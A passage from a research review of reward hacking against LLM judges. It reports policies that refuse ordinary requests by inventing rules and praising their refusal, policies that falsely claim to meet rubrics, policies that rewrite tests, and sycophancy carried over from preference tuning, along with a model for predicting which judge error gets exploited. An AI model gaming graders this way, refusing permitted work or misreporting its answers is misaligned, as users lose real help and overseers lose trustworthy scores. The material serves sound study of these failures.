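Every non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, whatever its size. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same policies fell. With a larger judge, these scores peaked higher and fell later. With the 14-billion-parameter judge and a Llama policy, the researchers tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but none prevented the hacking, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for reward models. Giving the same judge a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B for each prompt didn't prevent it either.

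When Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse ordinary requests. It made up a rule against the request, cited it, and then praised its own refusal as correct. The judges had seemed to solve the problem because GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose along with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues discovered the strategy by reading the answers, and found it throughout the more than 100 they checked. The judging prompt already included a warning against answers written to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the warning failed.

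The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The table shows scores in percent, corrected for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, reasoning judge that compared pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, reasoning judge that gave single scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
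| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 72.5 | 47.9 |

A small model that declined to write anything scored 89.6% on creative writing. The policy trained with pairwise comparisons took a related approach, adding requirements the user had never stated and then meeting them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as part of the request.

These results weaken the idea that switching to a new judge stops a policy's learned exploits from working. The policy that refused requests was trained on single scores from a Qwen judge, yet it won pairwise comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a developer had collected its answers for another round of preference tuning, GPT-4.1 might well have marked the refusals as the chosen answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zhou (2026), who trained Qwen3 policies on maths problems through self-play,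 using a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

The self-praise would look the same whether the policy had learned something general about graders or had only found a phrase that happened to raise its reward. Policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model. Lyu and colleagues tested this dependence on the starting model directly, using judges with biases they had built in.

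All three starting policies were instruction-tuned models that could already refuse requests. Liu and colleagues didn't test a policy that had only been through SFT, so their experiment can't show whether earlier preference tuning made the strategy easier to find.

### Accurate judges can still train bad policies

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, such tests predicted training results poorly. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely than the reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet GPT-OSS-120B gave far higher ratings to the policies trained with the smaller judge.

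How a judge had learned to reason mattered more. Liu and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with reinforcement learning alone, so it never saw GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Its agreement was 85.1, less than a point lower, but policies trained against it hacked it much as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges. One explanation is that imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning gave a judge that model's weaknesses as well as its standards. A policy that learned to fool the judge would then fool GPT-OSS-120B too, and its high scores would partly reflect those shared weaknesses.

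Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a milder mismatch in rubric-based training on medical and science questions. They had judges mark each criterion either true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the scale made verdicts less accurate in all four settings tested, but it produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, and the finer scale broke many of the ties that true-or-false marks often leave. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, for example, more than half of the 28 pairs are ties.

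Most of the improvements were small, and the policies had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers against rubrics, so the scores would not have reflected any decline in qualities the rubrics didn't cover.

A judge's accuracy does make some difference to hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* studied judges that follow a prompt, have no reference answer and don't change during training. Within a model family, policies tended to hack the weaker judges faster. The effect of policy size was mixed.

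### Useful habits that a judge doesn't reward

Training against a judge can also remove behaviour that earlier stages taught. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in an experimental version of Gnani.AI's 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. SFT and a round of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, including a reward for using the right language, had already taught the model to give short answers when a task called for them and to translate into the language requested.

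The judge was a 26-billion-parameter model that reasoned about two answers, scored both and ranked them. Most of its training examples were pairs in Indian languages labelled by Gemini Flash, so Gemini Flash's preferences influenced the policy through the judge. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter judge, but nobody had checked it against the preferences of people who speak those Indian languages. In each group of 16 answers, the judge compared each answer only with its two neighbours in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

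After 20 training steps, the policy had gained 13.2 points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But on translation into English, the share of its answers in the requested script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The policy often copied the source text. The reward included a separate term for script consistency, which evidently didn't cover this case.

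The policy also lost 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short phrase from a passage. It usually still found the phrase but now put it in a full sentence, and these tests use an F1 score, which penalises extra words. A correct one-word answer scores 1 on its own but 0.18 in a ten-word sentence. For many users the sentence would be no worse, so this loss is partly a matter of format, whereas a translation that stays in the original language is a real failure.

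The policy became better at several things the judge never tested directly, so the run doesn't fit the strict definition of reward hacking. The training damaged behaviour that the reward ignored. Raj and colleagues supported this reading by changing the model's weights without further training. Moving the weights halfway back to the earlier checkpoint recovered 41% of the performance lost on the short-answer tests. Moving them further in the direction they had shifted during training against the judge increased that loss by about a third.

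The judge also never received the policy's hidden reasoning, so its scores did not protect that reasoning from other training pressures. When the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning in each group, average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. A bonus for staying near a target length still cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, the maths contest, by more than 25 points. The researchers settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous length limit.

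They then tried to balance the judge with tasks that have checkable answers, using 70% judged prompts and 30% maths and multiple-choice questions. The checks returned only right or wrong. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in 44% of groups, and these groups provide no training signal because GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group. The training code discarded the 35% to 49% of checkable groups where every attempt scored the same, but kept every judged group because the judge always ranked one answer above another. The actual mix was therefore closer to 80:20. A recipe's stated share of judged prompts can understate how much of the training signal comes from the judge.

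## How the starting model decides which judge error gets exploited

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answer, but a policy trained against it usually learns to produce only one or two of them. The kinds it learns depend on the policy as well as the judge, because training can reinforce only what the policy already writes. Preference tuning could therefore influence which of a later judge's errors the policy exploits, by making some kinds of bad answer more common.

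Lyu and colleagues predict which error that will be from each pattern's exposure, the number of undeserved rewards it can expect per training step at the start of reinforcement learning:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per step, $p$ is the probability that an answer shows the pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. If 2% of 256 answers consist of a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 3.1.

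### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

To test whether exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers. The judges compared its answers with reference answers. None of the fourteen patterns contained a solution; they included random characters, "Thought process:", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer was correct. The policy almost never wrote any of them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all.

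The researchers therefore planted the patterns during SFT, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third, regardless of how often the judges accepted it. Because no earlier judge had selected the patterns, the experiment tests whether a common pattern gets exploited, but not whether preference tuning makes it common.

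Before training, they measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems. The table shows the rates for two of the patterns.

| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, thinking off | 85% | 3% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% |

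Qwen3.6 dates from 2026, so even a recent judge can have a serious weakness for one string. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B's 69% rate for "{" is far above the 8.3% that Huang and colleagues found for symbol-only answers in general. The rate for a single string can differ from the average for its kind by as much as 67 points, so an audit should use the strings that the policy writes.

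Each GRPO run lasted 300 steps of 256 answers, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Lyu and colleagues trained all three policies with each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. Three more judges added nine runs on hard problems, and three control runs used policies without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it and were wrong, but that the judge marked correct, rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

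Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither. The control runs had no exploitation.

The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent. False-positive rates alone also did nearly as well as exposure at the broader task of separating the patterns a policy exploited at some point from those it never did. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.937 for false-positive rates and 0.974 for exposure. Knowing the policy therefore helped most in predicting which of several weaknesses it would exploit first.

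A judge's accuracy on real answers was a misleading guide to how often policies exploited it. R1-Distill-Verifier graded 97.9% of real answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the DeepSeek model it came from. Yet policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the DeepSeek model in only one.

Exposure also predicted how soon exploitation began: when exposure doubled, it began in about half as many steps. By then, the policies had collected between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards for the winning pattern. In the 36 runs, exploitation did not begin within 300 steps for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

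### Low doses and later takeovers

The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the SFT examples, far more than a developer would likely leave in by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure had either the lower false-positive rate or the lower propensity, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, with exposure calculated as propensity times false-positive rate.

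| Judge | Exploited first | Other planted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast of advanced analysis: 2.1% × 61%, exposure 3.3 | Claim with a promised proof: 0.6% × 90%, exposure 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.5% × 69%, exposure 4.3 | "Thought process:": 0.7% × 86%, exposure 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim with a promised proof: 1.4% × 90%, exposure 3.2 | Fake system notice: 1.9% × 30%, exposure 1.4 |

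Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. Exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, within the predicted ranges but earlier than the central predictions of 59 to 84.

The first pattern to spread didn't always remain the most common. In three of the four runs where it had the lower false-positive rate, the other planted pattern began to spread 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. This happened because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average approaches that pattern's own acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts more often can still score above average. In the fourth run, the first pattern remained because the policy had stopped producing the other one. Preference tuning might similarly determine which habit spreads first but not which one the policy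 ends up with.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule rejecting the pattern that had dominated the first time, another pattern took over, and exploitation of the judge started only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

### Why easy problems were safe

None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, although some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. Part of the reason is how GRPO turns an acceptance into an advantage.

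Suppose a judge only accepts or rejects, and accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers. The mean reward is $q$. Each of the $8q$ accepted answers is $1-q$ above the mean, and each of the $8(1-q)$ rejected answers is $q$ below it. The squared deviations therefore sum to

$$8q(1-q)^2 + 8(1-q)q^2 = 8q(1-q)$$

Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, so an accepted answer has the advantage

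$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts seven, each accepted answer's advantage is 0.35. An undeserved acceptance therefore has seven times as much effect when the judge rejects the other seven answers as when it accepts six of them.

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. So an accepted empty answer had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Olmo 3 doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantage would still have been about twice as large on hard problems.

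Rejections matter as well, because they push a pattern down. If a judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$, its average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}$$

For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 60%, the average advantage is +0.94 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers and −0.10 when it accepts 65%. On easy problems, such a pattern can be rewarded often and still become less common, because ordinary answers are rewarded slightly more often. When Lyu and colleagues replaced $f$ in the exposure score with a version of this average advantage, the area under the curve rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

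The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the contrast. For advice or creative writing, the closest equivalent to an easy problem is a prompt where the judge already scores most answers highly. On such a prompt, a habit that the judge overrates would give an answer less of an advantage over the others.

### An idealised two-stage calculation

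Lyu and colleagues set the policy's propensities by hand. When the same judge grades both stages, preference tuning could set them instead. The formula for the best policy under DPO can be used to estimate how large this effect might be. The estimate below is calculated under ideal conditions, not measured.

That policy reweights each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way*. If a judge adds a bonus $b$ to every answer with some feature, and rewards otherwise don't depend on that feature, the bonus multiplies the odds of the feature by $\exp(b/\beta)$.

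Suppose a feature appears in 0.1% of answers and a judge gives it a bonus of 0.5. Under the model of preferences behind DPO, the judge picks the answer with the feature in 62% of otherwise even pairs, a fairly modest bias. Preference tuning with $\beta$ = 0.1 multiplies the feature's odds by $e^5$, or about 148, so the feature ends up in about 13% of answers. If the same judge then grades 256 answers per step in reinforcement learning, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 for answers with the feature, the exposure (the expected number of answers with the feature per step times the false-positive rate) is about 20, compared with 0.15 without preference tuning.

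| $\beta$ | Increase in odds | Share of answers after DPO | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 times | 12.9% | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 12 times | 1.2% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 0.3% | 0.4 |

Lyu and colleagues' timing formula predicts that exploitation begins after about 1,900 steps at an exposure of 0.15 and after about 13 steps at an exposure of 20. Both exposures are outside the range they tested, but the calculation shows how a habit too rare to matter in a normal run could become an immediate problem. The result also depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the exposure is just below the lowest level at which any pattern took off in their 36 runs.

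DPO can only produce this increase if some preference pairs have the feature in one answer but not the other. If the policy writes both answers in 10,000 pairs, a feature with a frequency of 0.1% will appear in only about 20 of the 20,000 answers, which is little evidence for learning a 148-fold increase. Pairs written by other models might contain the feature much more often, or not at all. Real DPO runs also either fall short of the ideal policy or overshoot it, as Geng and colleagues' model did when it turned nearly every word into a heading.

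A nearly universal habit also gains little, because a bonus shared by all eight answers in a group cancels. If 95% of answers have the habit, all eight have it in about two-thirds of groups, and training on those groups neither strengthens nor corrects it. At 13%, hardly any groups are uniform in this way, but 67% contain at least one answer with the habit, compared with 0.8% when its frequency is 0.1%. The next judge therefore has many more chances to reinforce a habit that preference tuning has made fairly common than one that is very rare or nearly universal.

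### When exposure is not enough

Exposure is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show whether a judge accepts an error on every prompt or only on a few. Li and colleagues studied this difference with a model of about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 multiplication problems. A program, not a language-model judge, accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one, but the false-positive rate was identical.

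At the start, 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when the program accepted a different wrong answer for each problem and 16% when it accepted the same one for all of them. The 16% is an average over ten runs that varied widely, but with GRPO training, the share rose by 66 percentage points in the shared case and fell by 10 in the other. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the program rejects a wrong answer on one problem, that answer also becomes less likely on the others, which can't happen if the program accepts it on every problem.

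A judge's preference for a reassuring paragraph probably resembles the shared case, because such a paragraph fits almost any request for advice. An error that depends on the details of one question is closer to the other case. This extrapolates from a very small model and a different kind of grader, but it suggests that stylistic errors may spread more easily than one would expect from their false-positive rates.

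Differences between training recipes also limit how much can be predicted from the starting policy. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran reinforcement learning 325 times on coding problems whose tests had deliberate loopholes, and recorded when at least half of the policy's answers exploited one. A policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing.

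Training on easy problems first led to earlier cheating than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems later in training, where correct answers are rare and compete little with cheating. That agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems. However, Deng and colleagues predict when cheating takes over under different training recipes, while Lyu and colleagues predict which error comes first under a nearly fixed recipe. Exposure is therefore more reliable for comparing patterns within a planned run than for comparing one run with another.

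### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Empty answers to maths problems are very different from the habits a judge might encourage in advice or writing. Wang and colleagues studied more similar habits in an environment called CHERRL, where a language model scores answers against a rubric and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever it finds a chosen feature. The features were particular words, self-praise, a rigid format and a tone that included blessings. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), with one feature per run. They varied the grader in the reinforcement-learning stage but not the policy's earlier training.

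Exploitation began when the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the bonus had made the biased reward clearly different from the rubric score. The odds ratio in the table, calculated from the first 60 steps, is the odds that an answer that did well on the rubric had the feature, divided by the same odds for an answer that did not do well.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
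|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Format | Never | – |

Within each dataset, exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Such a feature gets reinforced along with those answers, even before the bonus makes much difference. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so the bonus first had to offset their lower rubric scores. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly, and the features also differed in other ways.

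Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made exploitation start earlier, but by less than one might expect. The start moved from step 316 to step 262 for format on VerInstruct, and from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench.

Wang and colleagues suspect that, in the two settings without exploitation, the policy produced the rewarded feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it, as expected when exposure is low. A longer run might still have led to exploitation. The policy's abilities also affected how fast a feature spread. After exploitation began, format spread much more slowly than the other features. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

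These results suggest a second way that preference tuning could make later reinforcement learning more likely to exploit a judge's bias. If the chosen answers combine good advice with a reassuring paragraph, the policy may learn to produce the two together. Reassuring paragraphs would then be more common and more closely tied to high scores when reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

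### Cheating examples in fine-tuning data

Experiments with checkable tasks provide more direct evidence that earlier training can determine what later training exploits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave the small model Qwen2-0.5B a task with a twelve-digit answer, but the grading program checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward.

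The SFT data contained correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the program would reject. Correct solutions and copied hints each made up 40% of the examples in one mixture and 30% in the other. GRPO produced nearly the same outcome from both. Correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5% with the first mixture and from 30.5% to 2.2% with the second, while the program accepted about 99% of answers by the end. Because both mixtures contained as many copied hints as correct solutions, the comparison doesn't show how much the balance between them matters, and Moya and colleagues say that it does not isolate the effect of the starting mix.

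The simulations isolate the effect of the starting model. A simple policy chose among a fixed set of responses, and in every run the grader initially accepted two-thirds of its choices. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising. The grader gave correct and incorrect accepted responses the same reward, so the outcome depended on how common each was at the start.

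Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a more natural source of cheating. The task was to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic, and a short test program checked the result. The policy could solve the problem, rewrite the test, or change the target. To make SFT data, they collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept had passed by cheating.

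Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on those solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems, and Qwen3-8B also cheated on most of them during training. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after seeing the same examples, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

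More cheating examples could overcome some of this resistance. When they made up 5%, 10% or 20% of a smaller dataset, Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% each time, and larger shares only made it reach that rate sooner. Khalifa and colleagues tested these shares only on 3-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear whether Llama-3.1-8B would have responded the same way. The share of cheating examples in the data is only a rough guide to how likely a model is to cheat after training. Lyu and colleagues measured that likelihood directly by sampling.

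The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. The models' different sizes or earlier training could also explain this difference.

Countdown-Code used the same flawed test at both stages, first to select the SFT examples and then to supply the reward. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating solution from the SFT data and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same flawed test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This is close to the comparison needed to detect carry-over, because only the selection of the early examples changed. But the grader was a test program, the early stage was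 SFT instead of preference tuning, and the comparison covered only one model.

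## Whether habits from earlier training persist in later judged training

Experiments with planted habits show that reinforcement learning can exploit habits left by an earlier stage, but not how often this happens when nobody planted them. The evidence on that comes from researchers who tested models after each stage of ordinary training, mostly for length, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user too readily), and false claims of quality. None of these pipelines used the same judge to label the preference pairs and later supply the reward, so the results are more about carry-over in general than about shared graders.

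### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

The clearest case of growth is in *OPD Before RL* (2026). Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies on science questions with rubrics and compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning. In the SFT version, a larger teacher model read each rubric and wrote answers for the policy to imitate. In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers, and at every token training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher that could see the rubric. Both policies then went through GRPO, with Qwen3-32B marking each criterion as met or not.

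During reinforcement learning, the SFT policy increasingly described good answers instead of giving them. Asked for a derivation in physics, it wrote that the full derivation was there, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. The distilled policy's reply to the same question contained real formulas but scored 0.648. In the case of the woman whose sister wants money, the policy would similarly say it had provided a clear refusal and some wording to say aloud, without providing either.

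After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the SFT policy's answers and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. The researchers then had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. Unflagged answers kept their old scores. The SFT policy's average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which means its flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57 points out of a possible 1. The distilled policy's average fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

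Nearly all of that drop came from the new instructions. A further check of the quotations lowered the average by only 0.02. Qwen3-32B could evidently detect most of the hollow answers when prompted to check for them. The stricter prompt might still not have prevented the problem during training, since the policy could have learned to exploit something that prompt missed.

By step 600, all eight answers in a group received full credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer strengthen or correct the habit on those prompts.

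### Did imitation plant the claims?

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers may have included claims of compliance, which the policy copied and the judge then rewarded. This would fit the experiments on exposure and the Countdown-Code result, in which a few cheating examples in the SFT data led to widespread cheating later.

The paper doesn't establish that the self-praising phrases carried over from the preparatory stage, though. It gives no figure for how common they were just before reinforcement learning, or in policies that skipped the preparatory stage. The teacher was told to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring, so its answers may have contained few such phrases. Reinforcement learning can also produce self-praise without this preparation, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges.

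A second run provides somewhat better evidence that the first stage influenced what the policy exploited. This time the teacher's instructions asked for a complete answer and did not mention maximising a score. The policy trained on those answers later wrote outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a numerical example and discuss the effect on performance, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the answers, and stricter grading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The distilled policy was again almost unaffected.

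The two runs used different teacher prompts and produced different exploits, although Qwen3-32B was the judge in both. But there was only one run per prompt, and the researchers searched for a different pattern in each.

The SFT and distilled policies also differed in more than the phrases they might have copied. On health questions, SFT left the policy with lower token entropy, meaning that it concentrated its probability on fewer possible next words. Such a policy may explore less and settle sooner on whatever the judge first rewards. Sampling the teacher's answers at a higher temperature raised the entropy but not the early reward, which was 0.709 after 200 steps, compared with 0.711 for ordinary SFT and 0.776 after distillation. Entropy therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference in reward. The researchers didn't test whether entropy affected the false claims.

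It is also unclear how much of the problem reached the policies in the paper's main comparison. There, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to new science questions and was also instructed to ignore unsupported claims. Policies trained with SFT and reinforcement learning scored 0.682 with 3 billion parameters and 0.815 with 7 billion. Both scores are well above 0.404 and higher than those of policies trained with reinforcement learning alone (0.620 and 0.651). The judges and questions differ, and the checkpoints may too, but the scores would probably have been lower if three-quarters of the answers had been hollow.

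The larger limitation for the question of shared graders is that the first stage trained the model to imitate a teacher. The teacher and the later judge used the same rubrics, but no judge compared answers before reinforcement learning began.

### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3

Preference tuning came first in the pipelines that Blank and colleagues studied. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They measured sycophantic agreement by how often a model switched from its correct answer to a wrong one.

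For the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning, so the habit clearly rose in preference tuning and then persisted. Blank and colleagues describe the last stage as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, but Qwen3 32B also judged responses to its chat prompts. It is unknown how many of those prompts had a user disputing a correct answer. If hardly any did, the judge had little chance to reward or punish the habit, and a flat rate would be expected.

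The GPT-4.1 judge, which ranked about half of the preference pairs, was probably not the main cause of the rise. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model only on the pairs it ranked, the rate rose to 21.1%, less than half of the original increase. When they used only the unjudged pairs, which favored Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's, the rate reached 38.1%.

Tülu 3 is stronger evidence against the judge being the cause. GPT judged all of its preference pairs, yet its rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The researchers then kept Tülu's prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from the two Qwen3 models, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. DPO on these pairs raised the rate to 27.0%.

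What mattered most was the contrast between the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained policies on answers from 15 pairs of models and tried to predict each policy's rate from

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. This explained 76% of the variation. It is also what the formula for the best DPO policy would suggest. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the policy's rate fell to 0.6%.

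Only 4% of the preference pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a stance the user had taken. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible didn't lower the rate. A more careful judge of individual pairs would therefore have found little wrong with them.

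A judge can still contribute indirectly. Blank and colleagues note that stronger models tend to give in more often and also to write the answers that a judge picks. As the judge, GPT-4.1 could therefore pass on the habit of giving in even if it chose the better answer every time, so replacing it with a more accurate judge wouldn't stop this.

### Other forms of sycophancy

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a different conclusion about where sycophancy comes from. They ran three benchmarks on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and the smaller SmolLM3 after each stage. On average across the benchmarks and models, the SFT models were already about as sycophantic as the final ones. In one test, the models responded to forum posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Olmo 3 offered emotional validation in 5% of its replies before post-training and 74%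 after SFT. (Human replies did so 7% of the time.)

That increase came before any preference tuning. But stronger models wrote much of the SFT data, and Yang and colleagues point out that those models had themselves been preference-tuned. Training on that data could have taught the model a judge's preferences by imitation.

On factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers by only 3.3 points, compared with 19 points in Blank and colleagues' test. The wording of the challenges probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues always challenged the model by pushing a specific wrong answer. When Blank and colleagues separately tested six challenges of that kind, Olmo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, which left DPO little room to raise the rate. It gave in 96.7% of the time after DPO and 94.5% at the end of training.

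Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two habits that such tests can mix up. The first is deferring to a claim included in the prompt with the question, which base models already do. The second, dropping an answer when the user merely objects, is largely absent from base models and appears in post-training.

They also separate how strongly a suggestion pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measure the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds, first without the suggestion in the prompt and then with it. The push is the drop in this lead. A push of 2 overturns an answer with a lead of 1.5 but not one with a lead of 3. Post-training tends to make models firmer, so a later stage can reduce the number of changed answers even if the user's opinion pushes the model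 as much as before. This may partly explain Tülu 3's falling rate.

Most of these tests use a language model to classify the replies. Parikh (2026) avoided this in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* by restricting replies to "yes" or "no". He asked about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, and measured how much more often a model's reply was "yes" when the user had already chosen the option.

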